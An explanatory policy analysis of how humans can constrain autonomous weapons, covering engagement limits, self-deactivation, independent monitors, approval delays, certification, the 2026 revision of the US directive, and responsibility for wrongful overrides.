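If there is no time for judgement during an attack, people can exercise it beforehand by limiting what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often. American policy relies heavily on this earlier judgement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" in the directive means a person assesses the surroundings and decides to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Such judgement does not require manual control or a human in the loop.

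Limits work best in areas that the commander knows and that change little, such as an empty stretch of sea. Short time limits help because information goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 39% within an hour and 8% within ten minutes.

The Red Cross also asked that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, so they can lose that status before the weapon reaches them, for example if soldiers leave a school they were using.

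Delegates disagreed about limiting the number of engagements. The December draft included such a limit, but the version discussed in September did not. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted the limit restored. Norway said that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent.

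If a drone mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, limiting it to one engagement before a person must authorise another could stop it from attacking more of them. This works only if that person knows what the last attack hit. This kind of limit is hardly practical for a ship under attack from many missiles, because a system restricted to five engagements would not engage the sixth missile.

The main objection to all these limits is that they don't make the weapon better at telling targets apart. A friendly lorry inside the permitted area during the permitted hour is as exposed as before. The rules also leave the size of the limits open, so even 24 hours over 1,000 square kilometres would count as a limit. The US directive requires a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and the Red Cross pointed out that the Geneva measures set no maximum area or duration.

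### Weapons that stop themselves

A built-in timer can end an engagement without an attentive person or a radio link. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A drone that has lost its link can't obtain that input, so it must terminate. A weapon can meet this requirement and still attack the wrong vehicle, if it does so within the permitted time and area.

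Treaties can set numerical limits on how often self-deactivation may fail. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows at most 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, written under the same convention, contains no comparable numbers.

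Engineers can also add an independent monitor, a second and simpler system that can block the weapon. One might work like this:

1. Before the mission, the commander loads the permitted area, running time, directions of fire and number of engagements.
2. During the mission, the monitor reads the time, the weapon's position and the direction of its barrel, preferably from its own sensors.
3. Before each shot, it compares these readings with the limits.
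4. If a reading is outside the limits or missing, it disconnects the firing circuit.

The monitor only compares a few numbers, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than software that recognises targets. It can react in milliseconds, and it doesn't become less reliable during a long watch, as a human operator can. It works best when the forbidden action is easy to define, such as a gun turning towards other guns in its own line.

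Step 4 involves a difficult choice about whether missing data should block the weapon. If they do, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming its satellite navigation, but if they don't, the same jamming removes the safeguard.

The main objection is that a monitor can make the same errors as the weapon. If both use the same radar, interference that creates a false missile track affects both. If they share a map that omits a hospital, neither has a record of it. Separate hardware doesn't help when the designers gave both systems the same mistaken definition of a missile. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them, and a second computer with those criteria would have misclassified the aircraft too.

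Suppose a weapon chooses a wrong target in ten of 10,000 engagements, and its monitor normally misses 10% of such errors. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the weapon's errors, about one wrong attack gets through. If five of the ten errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, about 5.5 get through. Improving the monitor's performance on the other five can prevent at most 0.5 of these attacks on average, so the designer would do better to give the monitor a different source of information.

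A monitor also blocks some sound engagements. If this one blocks 1% of them, it stops about 100 sound engagements to prevent at most nine wrong attacks. Crews may then switch it off, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking when it conflicted with Uber's own system.

Some proposals would have the machine hand over to a person instead of stopping. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. This is sensible for a drone that can circle while its operator works out what is wrong, but it would do little for a weapon that alerts its operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact, as the car in Tempe did.

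### Slowing the weapon or requiring approval

A designer can gain time by making the weapon wait for a fixed number of seconds or until a person approves. According to Gizmodo, the HALO Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a human commander to have the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. The five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation is a milder version of the same idea.

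Waiting for approval makes most sense when the target, such as a parked lorry, isn't about to hurt anyone. A weapon that needs approval holds fire if the operator's attention lapses, but requiring approval doesn't help if the operator approves by habit.

The main objection is that people the weapon defends can die because of the delay. During a five-second hold, a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes 1.5 km closer, and one at 900 metres a second, 4.5 km. In the earlier example of a ship's defences, the hold would use about a tenth of the time available to launch against the slower missile and half of it against the faster one.

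A designer could apply the delay only when the target's measured speed could belong to a friendly jet, and let the system fire at once on missiles flying faster than any aircraft in the area. The system would have to use the measured speed rather than its own label for the target, because the label may be wrong. A short delay might have helped the jets near the *Gettysburg* if someone had used it to check. It would not have helped the F/A-18 hit in 2003 if, as Hawley reports, the system was firing at a false ballistic missile track.

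### Better displays and practice with failures

A clearer display can shorten the time a person needs without slowing the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and these must show what the operator has to do and what the system will do. It also requires "transparent feedback on system status". This feedback might have prevented the April 2003 launch, when an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without accounting for the automatic mode.

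Status feedback helps less when the system misidentifies an object, because a display that reports that the system is working properly may even make the crew more confident in a wrong symbol. A more useful display would show independent evidence, such as raw camera images or planned flight routes, beside the system's recommendation and mark where the two disagree.

Designers could also make it easier for people outside the crew to stop a weapon. Near the *Gettysburg*, aircrew and staff officers recognised the mistake, but their calls for a ceasefire did not stop the second shot. A dedicated channel could sound an alarm at the firing console or pause the system for a few seconds. An enemy would try to imitate the signal, so the system would have to authenticate it. A force would also have to decide how many people may send it.

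Training works best for failures that crews can rehearse. Instructors can insert false tracks into exercises, vary them, and show afterwards which shots would have hit friendly forces. The main objection is that people are surprised by failures they haven't rehearsed, and Hawley doubts that better training would make anyone a reliable supervisor of a complex automated system. The GGE on LAWS draft tells states to prevent automation bias only "as much as possible", which is realistic given the research but doesn't set a standard to meet.

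### Certifying the weapon in advance

If people can't reliably catch a weapon's errors, it may be better to establish beforehand that it makes very few. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot who worked on many of the drone and missile experiments, argues for this in a 2019 article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* She says people are too slow and make too many mistakes under the pressure of combat for human control to be a dependable safeguard. She proposes that people instead certify that a weapon works, and that the weapon be required to perform better than a person would in similar circumstances.

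Her argument is strongest for narrow, fast tasks such as shooting down missiles over open water, where a supervisor can prevent few errors and may add some. Suppose that one in 1,000 engagements is faulty, and that the supervisor stops half of the faulty ones but also 1% of the sound ones. In 100,000 engagements, the supervisor stops 50 faulty ones and 999 sound ones. Supervision then does more good than harm only if stopping a sound engagement is less than about a twentieth as bad as allowing a faulty one. That is plausible when there is time to delay the attack, but much less so when a missile is approaching.

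Testing software is also more practical than studying crews, because researchers can run the same software through thousands of simulated engagements in a night but can surprise a crew only about once.

The main objection is that tests reveal little about conditions they don't include. Even under ideal conditions, showing with 95% confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error. For one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000. These trials must resemble actual use, but nobody knows exactly how a future enemy will try to deceive the weapon. A software update can also make some of the results obsolete.

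The U.S. Department of Defense directive accounts for several of these problems. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, new tests after changes, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly when they discover unintended behaviour. Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

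However, the directive exempts supervised weapons from that senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, and are meant to attack objects, not people. These weapons still have to pass tests. But the exemption depends partly on having a supervisor, and these weapons often leave the supervisor the least time to intervene. The Patriot, which defends against such attacks, hit two crewed aircraft in 2003.

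Certification also requires an organisation that carries it out. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, which is how a force would discover that a certified weapon no longer performs as it did in tests. The sample is small, not all of the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

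Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported near misses honestly, this record could show how often they catch a weapon's errors, which accident files can't show.

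### The revision of the American directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

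Congress may learn of a change to the directive before the public does. A 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline a week after the order. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes his warning that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also argued that adversaries might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, because the United States could lose the use of an ally's bases after a deadly mistake. He was describing a risk, and the new text could still keep the current safeguards.

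The White House memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A new directive based on this definition would still lack a time limit. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle, but a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault in every copy of a program also can't stop them all until the government agrees.

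Officials' descriptions of the current policy can be misleading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Defense Department official's claim that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service reads the policy differently. If "in the loop" means only that someone chose to switch the weapon on, having a human in the loop does not ensure that anyone can stop it.

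### Who answers for a wrong override

A person who intervenes can also be wrong. An operator may stop a weapon that was correctly firing at a missile, and the missile then hits a ship the weapon was defending. An operator may also overrule a weapon that is holding fire, and attack a civilian vehicle.

The directive and the Geneva draft contain no special rule for either case, so general principles apply. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because responsibility can't pass to a machine. The official quoted by NOTUS likewise placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command". An operator who overrules a weapon and orders an attack is therefore responsible for that attack, and the commanders who gave the orders or failed to prevent it may be too.

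A person can be responsible for a decision without being guilty of a crime. In the United Nations transcript, Singapore notes that the law judges people by the effects they could anticipate and does not require perfect prediction. Israel was open to an American suggestion that commanders should act in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. By that standard, an operator who made reasonable checks and still attacked the wrong vehicle may not have broken the law, but one who ignored a clear warning may have.

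When an operator wrongly stops a defensive weapon, the victims are usually on the operator's own side. The law of war barely covers such cases, so they are mostly left to military discipline. If a force punishes operators whose stops let a missile through but excuses those who let the weapon shoot down a friendly jet, operators will learn not to intervene. A commander can reduce this pressure by stating beforehand how sure an operator must be before stopping the weapon, and by accepting responsibility for stops that follow the instruction.

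To judge an operator fairly, investigators also need to know what the operator could see. The Senate committee's bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the HALO Act would require detailed records of how people made their decisions. These records should also show when each warning appeared on the display. If the first sign of an error appeared two seconds before launch, investigators have little reason to blame the operator for not stopping the shot. They should instead examine who approved a weapon that left the operator two seconds to react, and who ordered its use where friendly aircraft were flying.
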